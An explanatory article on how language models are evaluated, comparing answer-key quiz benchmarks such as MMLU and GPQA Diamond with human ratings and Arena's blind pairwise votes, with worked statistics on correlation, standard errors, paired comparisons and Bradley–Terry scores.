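# Human evaluation of AI models compared with quiz benchmarks: methods, costs and reliability

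## What quiz benchmarks and human ratings measure

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take in text and produce text in reply. The people who build, buy and study them compare them in two main ways. A quiz benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. In a human evaluation, raters read a model's answers, or work with the model for a while, and judge how good it was. Either method can be used to rank the same models. Researchers disagree about which ranking deserves more trust, and much of the disagreement arises because the two methods measure different things.

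### One request, scored in different ways

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, one of the best-known quiz benchmarks. MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. One medical question describes a 33-year-old man who has low blood calcium after having his thyroid removed because of cancer. He bled during the operation, and the surgeons tied off several vessels in his neck. The test-taker must choose, from four options, the vessel whose damage explains the low calcium.

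A program gives the model a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, then up to five solved examples, the question, and the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the program takes the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's choice. Accuracy is the share of questions on which that choice matches the answer key. Blind guessing gives about 25%, and the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 43.9% in 2020. The model doesn't write an explanation in this set-up. Many newer quizzes let the model reason at length before answering, but the program still checks only the final answer.

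Now suppose the patient himself types: I had my thyroid out last week and my calcium is low, what went wrong and should I worry? No stored letter fits. A good reply might name the likely cause, list the warning signs and say when to ring the surgeon, and a hundred different replies could do that well. The launch post for a voting website, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), gave this as the reason for turning to people: it is very hard to write a program that grades open-ended answers. (LMSYS was the research group that started the site. The company that grew out of it, Arena, sells evaluations.)

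Chatbot Arena sends the patient's request to two models at once. The user sees both answers side by side without the models' names and can keep chatting if neither is clearly better (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The user then picks one, or presses "tie" or "both are bad", and the site reveals the names only after the vote. A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and a preference vote is such a judgment made by a person. The designers chose comparisons over scores because they saw no way to hold so many different users to one grading standard. The Bradley–Terry statistical model turns the votes into one number per model, fitted so that the gap between two numbers predicts which model wins.

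A rater can also judge a whole session with a model. In *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models*, Guo, Ji and colleagues (2025) had people with postgraduate training spend 20 minutes working with a model on a research problem from their own field, such as a literature review. This is a collaborative task, an open-ended job that a person works through with a model over several turns before rating the model. Each rater then scored the model from 1 ("very weak") to 5 ("very strong") on nine qualities, including accuracy, depth and speed of response. The average of such scores is called the mean opinion score.

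The term "mean opinion score" comes from telephone engineering, where listeners sat in a quiet room and rated the quality of a call. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2016), has a standard for the vocabulary, so that readers can tell whether a score is about listening, talking or conversing, and whether it came from people or a formula. Averaging the ratings treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, though raters may not see them as equal. Raters also tend to use the whole scale whatever they are judging, so a 4.1 in one study may not mean the same quality as a 4.1 in another. Pairwise comparison avoids the scale, but a vote records only which answer won, not by how much.

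The thyroid patient's case shows how human ratings and quiz scores can disagree. He could easily prefer a warm, clear reply that names the wrong blood vessel as the cause, since he has no way of checking it. And a model that answers every multiple-choice question correctly might write to him in terms he cannot follow.

### Objective scoring and working alone are separate things

Evaluators choose whether to use a quiz or involve people, and they separately choose whether to measure something objective or subjective. These two choices are easy to confuse because quizzes seem objective and human involvement seems subjective.

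Evaluations differ in how they score a model and in whether the model works alone or with a person. *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods* (Belz, Mille and Howcroft, 2020) distinguishes objective assessment, which counts or measures something, from subjective assessment, which relies on ratings, opinions and preferences. Both kinds of assessment are used for models working alone and for models working with a person.

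| | Objective scoring | Subjective scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | A program checks MMLU answers against the key | Translators grade finished machine translations |
| Person working with a model | Researchers check a person's diagnosis against doctors' lists | A person marks a 20-minute session from 1 to 5 |

People most often overlook the lower left cell. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of an illness and asked which conditions might explain it and how urgently to seek care. Some had a chatbot to help, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. The researchers compared the conditions people named with lists drawn up by four doctors, so participants' opinions of the chatbot did not affect the score. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9%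 of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, built a similar test from MMLU itself, in which people discussed a question with a model and then gave an answer, which the researchers scored with the ordinary key.

So a human study can have an outcome as objective as any quiz's, but an objective outcome can still depend on judgment. In the medical study, three doctors first had to agree on the right course of action for each case. The researchers then used a fixed rule to score participants against this answer key.

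Chatbot Arena only partly fits the right-hand column. Voters write their own prompts and can continue the conversation, as they would when working with a model, but conversations in the site's early data averaged 1.3 turns, so most voters were in effect grading a single answer.

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) classifies measurements by three distinctions. The first is whether the judgment comes from the user or from a third party who never used the system. The second is whether it concerns quality or preference, since a reader can think a story is well made and still not like it. The third is whether it concerns the final output or the process that led to it. Together these distinctions give eight kinds of measurement, and according to the paper, standard benchmarks cover one of them.

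### Reliability and validity

Much of the argument about quiz benchmarks and human ratings concerns their reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what people say it captures.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows two terms from the social sciences for errors in a score. An item-specific error comes from the question, such as confusing wording, while a measurement error comes from the circumstances, such as a tired participant. Quizzes suffer mostly from errors of wording and choice of question. Rerunning the same quiz does not remove these errors, so a model can score 86% every time on a badly chosen set of questions. Human ratings are also affected by the rater's tiredness, mood and taste. Researchers therefore also report inter-rater agreement, which is how often different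 raters judge the same item alike, or how far their agreement exceeds chance (usually measured with kappa or alpha).

Validity depends more on the claim a score is used to support than on the score itself. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark targets. An MMLU medical score is decent evidence that a model can answer medical exam questions. To support the claim that the model can advise a patient, a test should also cover the important parts of the job (content validity), somewhat resemble the real setting (ecological validity) and predict later performance (predictive validity). Similarly, preference votes are good evidence of what those voters liked, but weaker evidence that the winning answer was right.

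Bean, Kearns and their co-workers reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Of these, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching against an answer key, and 13.0% relied at least partly on human ratings. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, and just over half offered any evidence of construct validity.

### How to compare two rankings

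A common way to check validity is to test whether two measures of the same thing move together. Researchers use three coefficients for this, each running from -1 (perfect opposition) to 1 (perfect agreement), and the three can differ widely for the same data. The following example uses five invented models.

| Model | Quiz accuracy | Quiz rank | Mean opinion score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
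| Alder | 90% | 1 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Birch | 88% | 2 | 4.2 | 2 |
| Cedar | 86% | 3 | 4.1 | 3 |
| Dogwood | 84% | 4 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Elm | 52% | 5 | 2.9 | 5 |

Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how close the points lie to a straight line. To calculate it, we multiply each model's difference from the average quiz score (80%) by its difference from the average human rating (3.9), then add up the products to get 34.2. We divide this by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences, √(1000 × 1.30), or about 36.1. The result is 0.95, which looks like near-perfect agreement.

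Spearman correlation compares models' ranks instead of their scores. With no ties, it equals 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Alder and Dogwood each differ by three places between the two rankings, and the other three models have the same rank in both, so S is 18 and the coefficient is 1 − 108/120, or 0.10.

Kendall correlation compares two rankings one pair of models at a time. Five models make ten pairs. The two methods agree on which model is better in five pairs (the four that include Elm, plus Birch over Cedar) and disagree in the other five. The correlation is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which is 0 here.

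All three coefficients are correct. Elm is far behind on both measures, and that one point accounts for nearly all of the Pearson figure. Without Elm, Pearson falls to -0.80, so among the four models that anyone would seriously consider, those with higher quiz scores tend to get lower ratings. A reported correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which coefficient was used and how wide a range of models was included. Rank measures also have a weakness, because they count a gap of 0.1 in opinion score as heavily as a gap of 1.1. If 0.1 is within the noise, the low Spearman figure may reflect unreliable ratings rather than any real disagreement.

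### A short history

People were rating machine translations before quiz benchmarks existed. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, trace the practice to the American ALPAC report of 1966, for which people graded translations for intelligibility and fidelity. By the 1990s, evaluators in a US defence programme were scoring fluency and adequacy from 1 to 5, with definitions as loose as "much meaning" for a 3, according to *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022).

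WMT, the main yearly machine translation contest, started with scores on a 5-point scale in 2006 and made ranking its official method from 2008, because its purpose was to order the systems. But the number of pairs to compare grows roughly with the square of the number of systems (ten systems make 45 pairs, fifty make 1,225), so in 2017 the contest went back to scoring translations individually, now on a scale from 0 to 100. Results also depended on who did the rating. Crowd workers in the 2020 Chinese-to-English contest placed one human translation last of nine entries, but professional translators who later marked individual errors for Freitag and colleagues placed it second of ten.

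Human evaluation was even less standardized in research on generating other kinds of text. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues reviewed 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (2020). They found 204 names for the qualities that raters judged, which they grouped into 71 distinct qualities. For 311 of the 478 evaluations, the papers did not give the question that raters were asked.

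Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2020 that generated text is notoriously difficult to evaluate, and that they had instead made a multiple-choice test that was simple to score. In spring 2023, Chatbot Arena began ranking models by people's votes on their generated text. Its first table ranked nine models on 4,700 votes collected over about a week. Vicuna, a model made by LMSYS, which ran the site, came first. By January 2024 the site had around 240,000 votes from 90,000 users.

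The newest human evaluations are planned studies, in which researchers recruit the raters and set the conditions. The study by Guo and colleagues was small, with 82 raters. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) is the largest covered here. In it, 23,404 people in the US and UK, chosen by age, ethnicity and politics, compared 28 models in conversations of at least three turns. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow work at Prolific, a company that supplies paid study participants and so has an interest in the method.

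*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. The share using an AI judge, a language model that rates or compares answers in place of a person, rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46%.

### What the camps disagree about

Researchers fall into roughly three camps. One favours tests with answer keys, which are inexpensive and reproducible. Chiang and colleagues grant those advantages but object that fixed questions leave out open-ended use, that the questions can leak into training data, and that many complex tasks have no single right answer. Petrova and colleagues accept most of this but also criticise open voting, because the voters are self-selected, the conversations are short, and one overall verdict doesn't show what people liked or disliked.

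Much of this can be tested. If the two kinds of ranking nearly always agree, the cheaper one will usually be enough. If they disagree, researchers need to show which better predicts how well real work gets done, and the medical study suggests that a high score for a model tested alone may not. Votes and marks are hard to interpret without knowing how much raters agree, and whether their differences are noise or real differences in what people want. Cost depends on how many ratings it takes to separate two close models, and whether AI judges can supply them for less while still matching human opinion. Developers also benefit from a high place on any leaderboard, so it matters which scores they can raise without improving the model.

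## The case for tests with an answer key

The attraction of an answer key is that nobody has to form an opinion to mark the test. Anyone with the questions and access to the model can run it again, a charming reply earns no extra marks, and a short formula gives the likely error in the score. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, call human evaluations expensive, slow and noisy, and benchmarks cheaper, faster and precise. (Most of them worked at Meta, which makes the models they studied.)

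Rerunning a benchmark is a useful way to check a developer's published score. Epoch AI, a research group, reran GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, on models whose developers had published their own scores. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch measured 84.8%. For one Mistral model, Epoch's score was higher than the developer's, at 51.3% against 48.6%. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Nobody can check a public vote so directly, because new voters write different prompts and have different tastes.

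A multiple-choice answer earns the same mark whether the paragraph before it is curt or friendly. Single overall scores also seem to rank models more reliably than Bradley–Terry scores. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) found this when comparing the two on real and synthetic data, but also found that overall scores could underrate a strong model that makes rare but serious errors.

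### From question to score

Most current tests let the model write freely, so the evaluator has to choose a prompt, a length limit, and a rule for finding the answer in the reply. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) usually took whatever followed "The answer is" and compared it with the key. They kept only models whose answers their program could extract more than 90% of the time.

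Each of these choices can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to what it knows. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested 49 versions of language models on MMLU and limited each reply to 16 tokens (words or parts of words). A program searched each reply for a letter from A to D and marked the answer wrong if it found none. Most of the replies without a letter came from wordy models that reached the limit before giving an answer. A longer limit would probably have raised only those models' scores.

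The same model can therefore get different scores on the same test. Epoch AI attributes such gaps to differences in settings but often cannot trace them, because evaluators often don't report the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Defenders of these tests can fairly reply that this is a failure of reporting, and that a single evaluator who tests every model the same way avoids most of the problem. Even then, a shared format can suit some models better than others.

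### How precise an accuracy score is

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and a model has probability p of answering a randomly chosen question correctly. Its average score is then p. A right answer lies 1 − p above that average and a wrong one lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², and this simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error:

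√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model scores 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/198), or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 74% to 86%. If a model scores 88% on the 14,042 questions in MMLU's test set, the standard error is about 0.3 points and the interval runs from 87.5% to 88.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

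In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, explains that the formula assumes the questions are random draws from a much larger, unseen pool. The standard error therefore estimates how far the score might move if the test had contained other questions from that pool. Test writers don't really draw questions at random, though, and a small standard error is evidence of reliability but not of validity.

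The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several of its questions. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34.

Some of the error comes from the model itself, which may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Evaluators can reduce this part by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In Miller's worked example, where the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, four attempts per question halve the total variance. No number of attempts can remove more than two thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute. It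 makes the model's answers more consistent, but it may raise the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 100% on one question and cut it from 40% to 0% on another. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the smallest variance an evaluator can reach.

The error in a benchmark score can be calculated, but people often don't report it, or report it wrongly. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, says that most of the literature still reports scores without error bars. Messing (2026) found that the standard errors from typical evaluation set-ups are 40 to 60% too small, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

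### Comparing two models on the same questions

Fixed questions have another statistical advantage, which is that every model faces the same ones. Suppose two models take GPQA Diamond with these invented results:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 141 | 22 |
| Model A wrong | 10 | 25 |

Model A scores 163 out of 198 (82.3%) and model B scores 151 (76.3%), a gap of 6.1 points. If we know only the two totals, we have to combine their standard errors of 2.7 and 3.0 points, which gives a standard error of about 4 points for the gap. The 95% interval is then 6.1 plus or minus 8 points, which extends below zero, so model B could be the better one.

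Comparing the models question by question gives a more precise estimate. Model A scores one point more than model B on 22 questions, one point less on 10, and the same on 166. The average difference per question is 12/198, or 0.061, and the average squared difference is 32/198, or 0.162. The variance is 0.162 − 0.061², or 0.158, and dividing by 198 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.8 points. The interval narrows to between 0.5 and 11.6 points, which no longer includes zero. It narrows because both models tend to get the same questions wrong. An unusually easy set of questions therefore raises both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes the shared increase.

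Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models across many tests and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about as large as that of a single model's score. Wang also calculated how pairing affects comparisons on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, a gap between separate scores must reach 11 points to be statistically significant with one attempt per problem. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many attempts reduces it to between 2 and 4.

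Those figures show when an observed gap is unlikely to be chance. An evaluator planning a test also wants a good chance of detecting a real gap, which is more demanding. For a test of 198 questions, Miller calculates that a paired comparison with one attempt per question would detect a true gap of 13.2 points four times out of five. With ten attempts per question, it would detect a gap of 7.5 points equally often. Detecting a 3-point gap that often takes about 1,000 questions, even if the models never vary their answers. Many announcements rest on leads of a point or two on GPQA Diamond, and by these figures most of those leads are weak evidence that one model is better. MMLU is large enough to detect gaps of that size.

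Open voting sites can't easily use this method, because each voter writes a new prompt and only two models answer it. Pairing also has a drawback for leaderboards. It gives a separate error for each pair of models, and Wang points out that a list with one error bar per model can't generally show these errors.

### What happens when models get nearly everything right

A precise test is no use for ranking the best models if they all get nearly full marks. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, has been removing famous quizzes from its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. In January 2026 it removed MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, as VentureBeat reported. The three highest MMLU-Pro scores on the company's *All evaluations* page are 89.8%, 89.5% and 89.5%. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, which it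 described as exceptional but saturated.

The usual reply is to write harder questions. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI did this with Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, according to Epoch AI. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, according to Scale Labs. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed the original exam as a legacy test. Artificial Analysis' index now uses HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions.

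Harder tests are often smaller, which makes their scores less precise. Artificial Analysis also uses a science test called CritPt, from which it removed the 30 problems that seven leading models solved on every attempt. That left 40. A model that solves half of them on a single attempt has a standard error of 7.9 points, nearly three times the figure for a model scoring 80% on GPQA Diamond. The company runs each problem five times, which reduces the error but can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 40 problems. Wang argues that harder questions can't yet make up for small samples.

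Evaluators can also mark more strictly. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One task is to count how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When the researchers gave credit only for consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the same models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. A quiz that looks saturated can therefore still show differences in how dependably models answer correctly, and evaluators need only an answer key to measure them.

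### Wrong answers in the key

Mistakes in the answer key matter more as scores rise. If 3% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 97%, and a model that scores 99% was probably trained on the key.

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions and found that 63 of the 69 disputed questions had wrong answers in the key, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). That is 1.2% of the questions they used, and the true share is higher if some errors caused no dispute. Error rates can be higher on harder material. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam could be incorrect, according to the Wikipedia article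 *Humanity's Last Exam*. The exam's makers partly replicated the finding and started a regularly updated version.

Errors in the answer key are also more common among the questions that models fail. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined a test of image questions that ten people had each answered, and counted an official answer as disputed if at most three of the ten had given it. The official answer was disputed for 13% of all questions, but for 53% of the questions that every model failed. Someone who builds a harder test by keeping only the questions that current models get wrong will therefore keep many of the errors too.

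A medical audit in *From Small to Large* (2026) suggests that wrong answer keys mostly don't change how models rank. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 check 612 questions without seeing any other model's answers, and had a second reviewer defend the published key against every complaint. Removing the questions behind the 125 complaints that survived raised the scores of all 12 models by two to three points and left the order unchanged, except that it separated two models that had been tied. This is not very surprising, because the researchers looked mainly at questions on which the leading models disagreed or all 12 failed, and removing a question that every model fails can't change the order. Still, an error of two or three points is about as large as the gaps between leading models on many tests, so it could change the ranking if it affected some models more than others.

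Evaluators can correct a key and rescore every model if they kept the models' answers, but they have to check each apparent error first. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a program flagged 27 repeated exam questions whose official answers seemed to conflict. Only 2 were real conflicts, and in 14 cases the questions shared their wording but depended on different pictures. Correction also can't help where specialists disagree. In the medical audit, 60 complaints survived about questions that divided the leading models. Only 4 concerned a plainly wrong key, and most of the others concerned ambiguous wording or a second, equally defensible answer.

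### Choosing from options and writing the answer

The options in a multiple-choice question can give away the right answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much they reveal by training a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where blind guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%. MMLU-Pro's makers had used an AI model to write extra wrong options, which seem to have made the right one easier to recognise. The experiment shows that the options contain usable clues, but not that ordinary models rely on them when they can read the question. Without the special training, the same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro.

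Chandak and colleagues propose removing the answer options. In their method, called answer matching, the tested model receives only the question and writes an answer, and a second model compares that answer with the stored one. The second model only has to check whether the answer means the same as the key, not whether it is true. For the thyroid question in MMLU, the stored answer is a branch of the thyrocervical trunk, an artery in the neck. The answer "the inferior thyroid artery" names such a branch and should get the mark, but a program that compared the words would mark it wrong.

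One test of this idea used mathematics problems whose answers a program could verify. It measured agreement with the program by Scott's pi, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A very small matching model scored 0.97. A much larger model that judged the answers without the key scored 0.72. The multiple-choice version of the same problems scored 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they couldn't solve without seeing the options. On GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, recent matching models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

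After the change, accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points across the models tested, and the best model scored about 60%. Several OpenAI models rose in the rankings, while some open models fell. A test that looks too easy in multiple-choice form may therefore remain useful in the new format for months or years.

Free-form versions also have drawbacks. Many questions make no sense without their options ("which of these is the odd one out?"), and others have several good answers. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions, which left 126 from GPQA Diamond and shifted the mix towards science and mathematics. A score of 60% on 126 questions has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. The human graders worked from the stored answers, so their agreement with the matching models is not evidence that those answers are correct. The researchers did not test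 whether a model could fool the matcher with vague answers or several answers at once. They suggest publishing multiple-choice scores as well, because a model that does well only on the free-form version would deserve a closer look.

### Work that has no single right answer

Free-form answers still need a reference answer to be graded against, and Chandak and colleagues say their method doesn't suit translation, summaries, proofs or programming. Much paid work consists of tasks like these. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model, including the two that top Epoch AI's benchmark index, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on tasks from its daily work.

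Objective scoring can cover more kinds of task than this objection allows. A working program can be written in countless ways, but an evaluator can run each one and see whether it passes a set of tests, which is how HumanEval scores answers. One test in the current Artificial Analysis index extends this approach well beyond short exercises. Models complete office workflows across simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and other applications, and a program checks the final state of each application. A model that breaks a rule along the way scores zero for the task.

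Tests that compare final answers with stored ones make up about 35% of that index by weight, and tests that use programs to check finished work make up another 30%. AI judges help to mark the remaining 35%, which includes reports, business analyses and changes to software that its maintainers would have to accept. Private tests now carry 60% of the total weight, up from 40% in September. Keeping questions secret makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it also stops outsiders from rerunning the test.

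## The case for blind votes by users

Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, doesn't need to keep its questions secret. Its users type whatever they like, so the questions are always new and developers can't train on future prompts. Nobody has to write an answer key, because the person who asked decides which answer was better. In slides for a conference talk, Chiang and colleagues described human satisfaction as "the ultimate end-to-end metric".

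The person who asked also knows things that an outside grader has to guess, such as whether they wanted a quick fix or a full explanation. On Arena's Discord server, only the person who wrote the prompt can now vote on the AI-generated videos made from it. Other members could also vote until March 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

Users also ask about far more subjects than a test writer would think of. Chiang and colleagues sorted the site's early prompts by topic and found 600 clusters, from poetry to medical questions, the largest of which held only about 1% of the prompts. But they expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models, so the prompts, though varied, may not be typical of what people ask at work.

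### One battle

Suppose a user asks two anonymous models to write a polite email to a landlord who wants to keep the user's deposit over a carpet stain that was there at move-in. Email A is short and firm, and email B is longer and mentions the law. The user asks both models for a friendlier tone, votes for A, and then learns which models wrote the emails.

Arena calls this a battle. A filter searches for the names of models and companies and removes conversations that give an identity away. Users can also choose two named models to compare, but those votes don't count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

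People who visit a voting site may type questions to test the models rather than questions they need answered. Since March 2026, Arena has partly addressed this by turning 10% of its ordinary chats, in which a user talks to one model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. The prompts in these battles tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve code. Arena began counting these votes in May, after finding that voters favoured the answer on the left and that models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat had an advantage.

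### From votes to scores

The simplest ranking would list the share of battles each model won, but that share depends on its opponents. Arena deliberately pairs models of similar strength more often, so a strong model faces harder competition than a weak one. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this by giving each model a score s and assuming that the chance of model i beating model j depends only on the gap between their scores:

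P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%. To find the scores, a program records each vote as h, which is 1 if the first model won and 0 if the second did. If p is the chance that the formula gives the first model, the likelihood of that vote is p^h × (1 − p)^(1 − h). Multiplying these figures for every vote gives the likelihood of the whole record, and the program looks for the scores that make it as large as possible. In practice it adds up logarithms, which has the same maximum:

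Σ [h log p + (1 − h) log(1 − p)]

Chiang and colleagues allow h to take any value from 0 to 1, so a tie can count as one half. The term for a tie is largest when p is 50%, so each tie pulls the two scores together. The formula can also correct for a known bias, such as the advantage of the left-hand position. Arena adds a term for this advantage to the gap between the scores and estimates the term's size from the votes.

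Here is an example with three invented models and 100 battles for each pair:

| Pair | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First model's share | Share predicted by fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fir and Hazel | 55 | 35 | 10 | 60% | 58.8% |
| Hazel and Larch | 52 | 32 | 16 | 60% | 58.8% |
| Fir and Larch | 60 | 28 | 12 | 66% | 67.2% |

No three scores can reproduce these results exactly. A share of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, and under the formula the odds multiply along a chain. Fir should therefore beat Larch at 2.25 to 1, or 69%, but it managed only 66%. The best fit is a compromise in which each model's predicted wins add up to its actual total. Fir's total is 60 + 66, or 126. If we set Hazel's score to 0, the symmetry of these results puts Fir at s and Larch at −s, and s has to satisfy

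100/(1 + e^−s) + 100/(1 + e^−2s) = 126

which gives s ≈ 0.358.

Arena publishes scores on a scale borrowed from the Elo ratings of chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Multiplying a score by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, converts it to this scale. Fir is then 62 points ahead of Hazel, and Larch is 62 behind. We can call them 1062, 1000 and 938, but 2062, 2000 and 1938 would do just as well, because only the gaps affect the predictions. On this scale the formula becomes

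P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

| Gap in points | Expected share for the higher-scoring model |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

The site first used actual Elo ratings, which change after every game and so depend on the order of the games. That suits chess because players improve and decline. A released model usually stays the same, so there is less reason to give its latest battles more weight. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley–Terry because it gives better estimates.

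One number per model can't describe every pattern of results. Suppose Fir wins 60% of votes against Hazel, Hazel wins 60% against Larch, and Larch wins 60% against Fir. All three get the same score, so the formula wrongly predicts 50% for every pair. Arena's method for calculating confidence intervals still works when real votes depart from the formula, but the intervals then describe the best-fitting scores, not how any particular pair would fare.

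### A two-point lead

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Arena's main text leaderboard by two points. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site, gives the margins of error and vote counts. The last column below comes from the November 22 leaderboard (Arena, 2026).

| Model | Score, early September | Votes, early September | Score and rank, November 22 |
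|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ± 5 | 27,189 | 1504 (6th) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1505 ± 4 | 72,099 | 1503 (7th) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1504 ± 11 | 2,906 | 1502 (9th) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1502 ± 4 | 60,103 | 1501 (10th) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) | 1499 ± 10 | 3,240 | 1493 (15th) |

A two-point lead means Fable 5 should win about 503 of every 1,000 battles against Opus 4.6, counting each tie as half a win. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on that lead is about plus or minus 6.4 points. Fable 5's true share could be anywhere from 49.4% to 51.2%, so the votes don't show which model people prefer.

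Arena deals with this by publishing a rank spread beside each rank. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one more than the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap. Fable 5's interval started at 1502, and the intervals of five other models in that week's top ten reached above that, so its spread ran from 1st to at least 6th. Fable 5.1 had far fewer votes, and its spread ran from 1st to at least 11th.

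By November, three versions of Google's Gemini 4 had taken the top three places, with 1527, 1520 and 1512 points. The September leaders had lost only a few points each and had dropped in rank mostly because new models scored higher. With a 7-point lead, the top model should win 51% of its battles against the runner-up. Even against the model in 15th place, 34 points lower, it should win only about 55%.

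These small gaps partly reflect what people ask. Chiang and colleagues report that an AI judge preferred GPT-4 to Llama 2 70B, both released in 2023, on 97% of sampled prompts about programming games in Python, but on only 53% of those asking for film recommendations. A leaderboard with many easy prompts will therefore show smaller gaps than one with mostly hard prompts. When Arena introduced a category for expert-level questions in November 2025, only 5.5% of prompts qualified.

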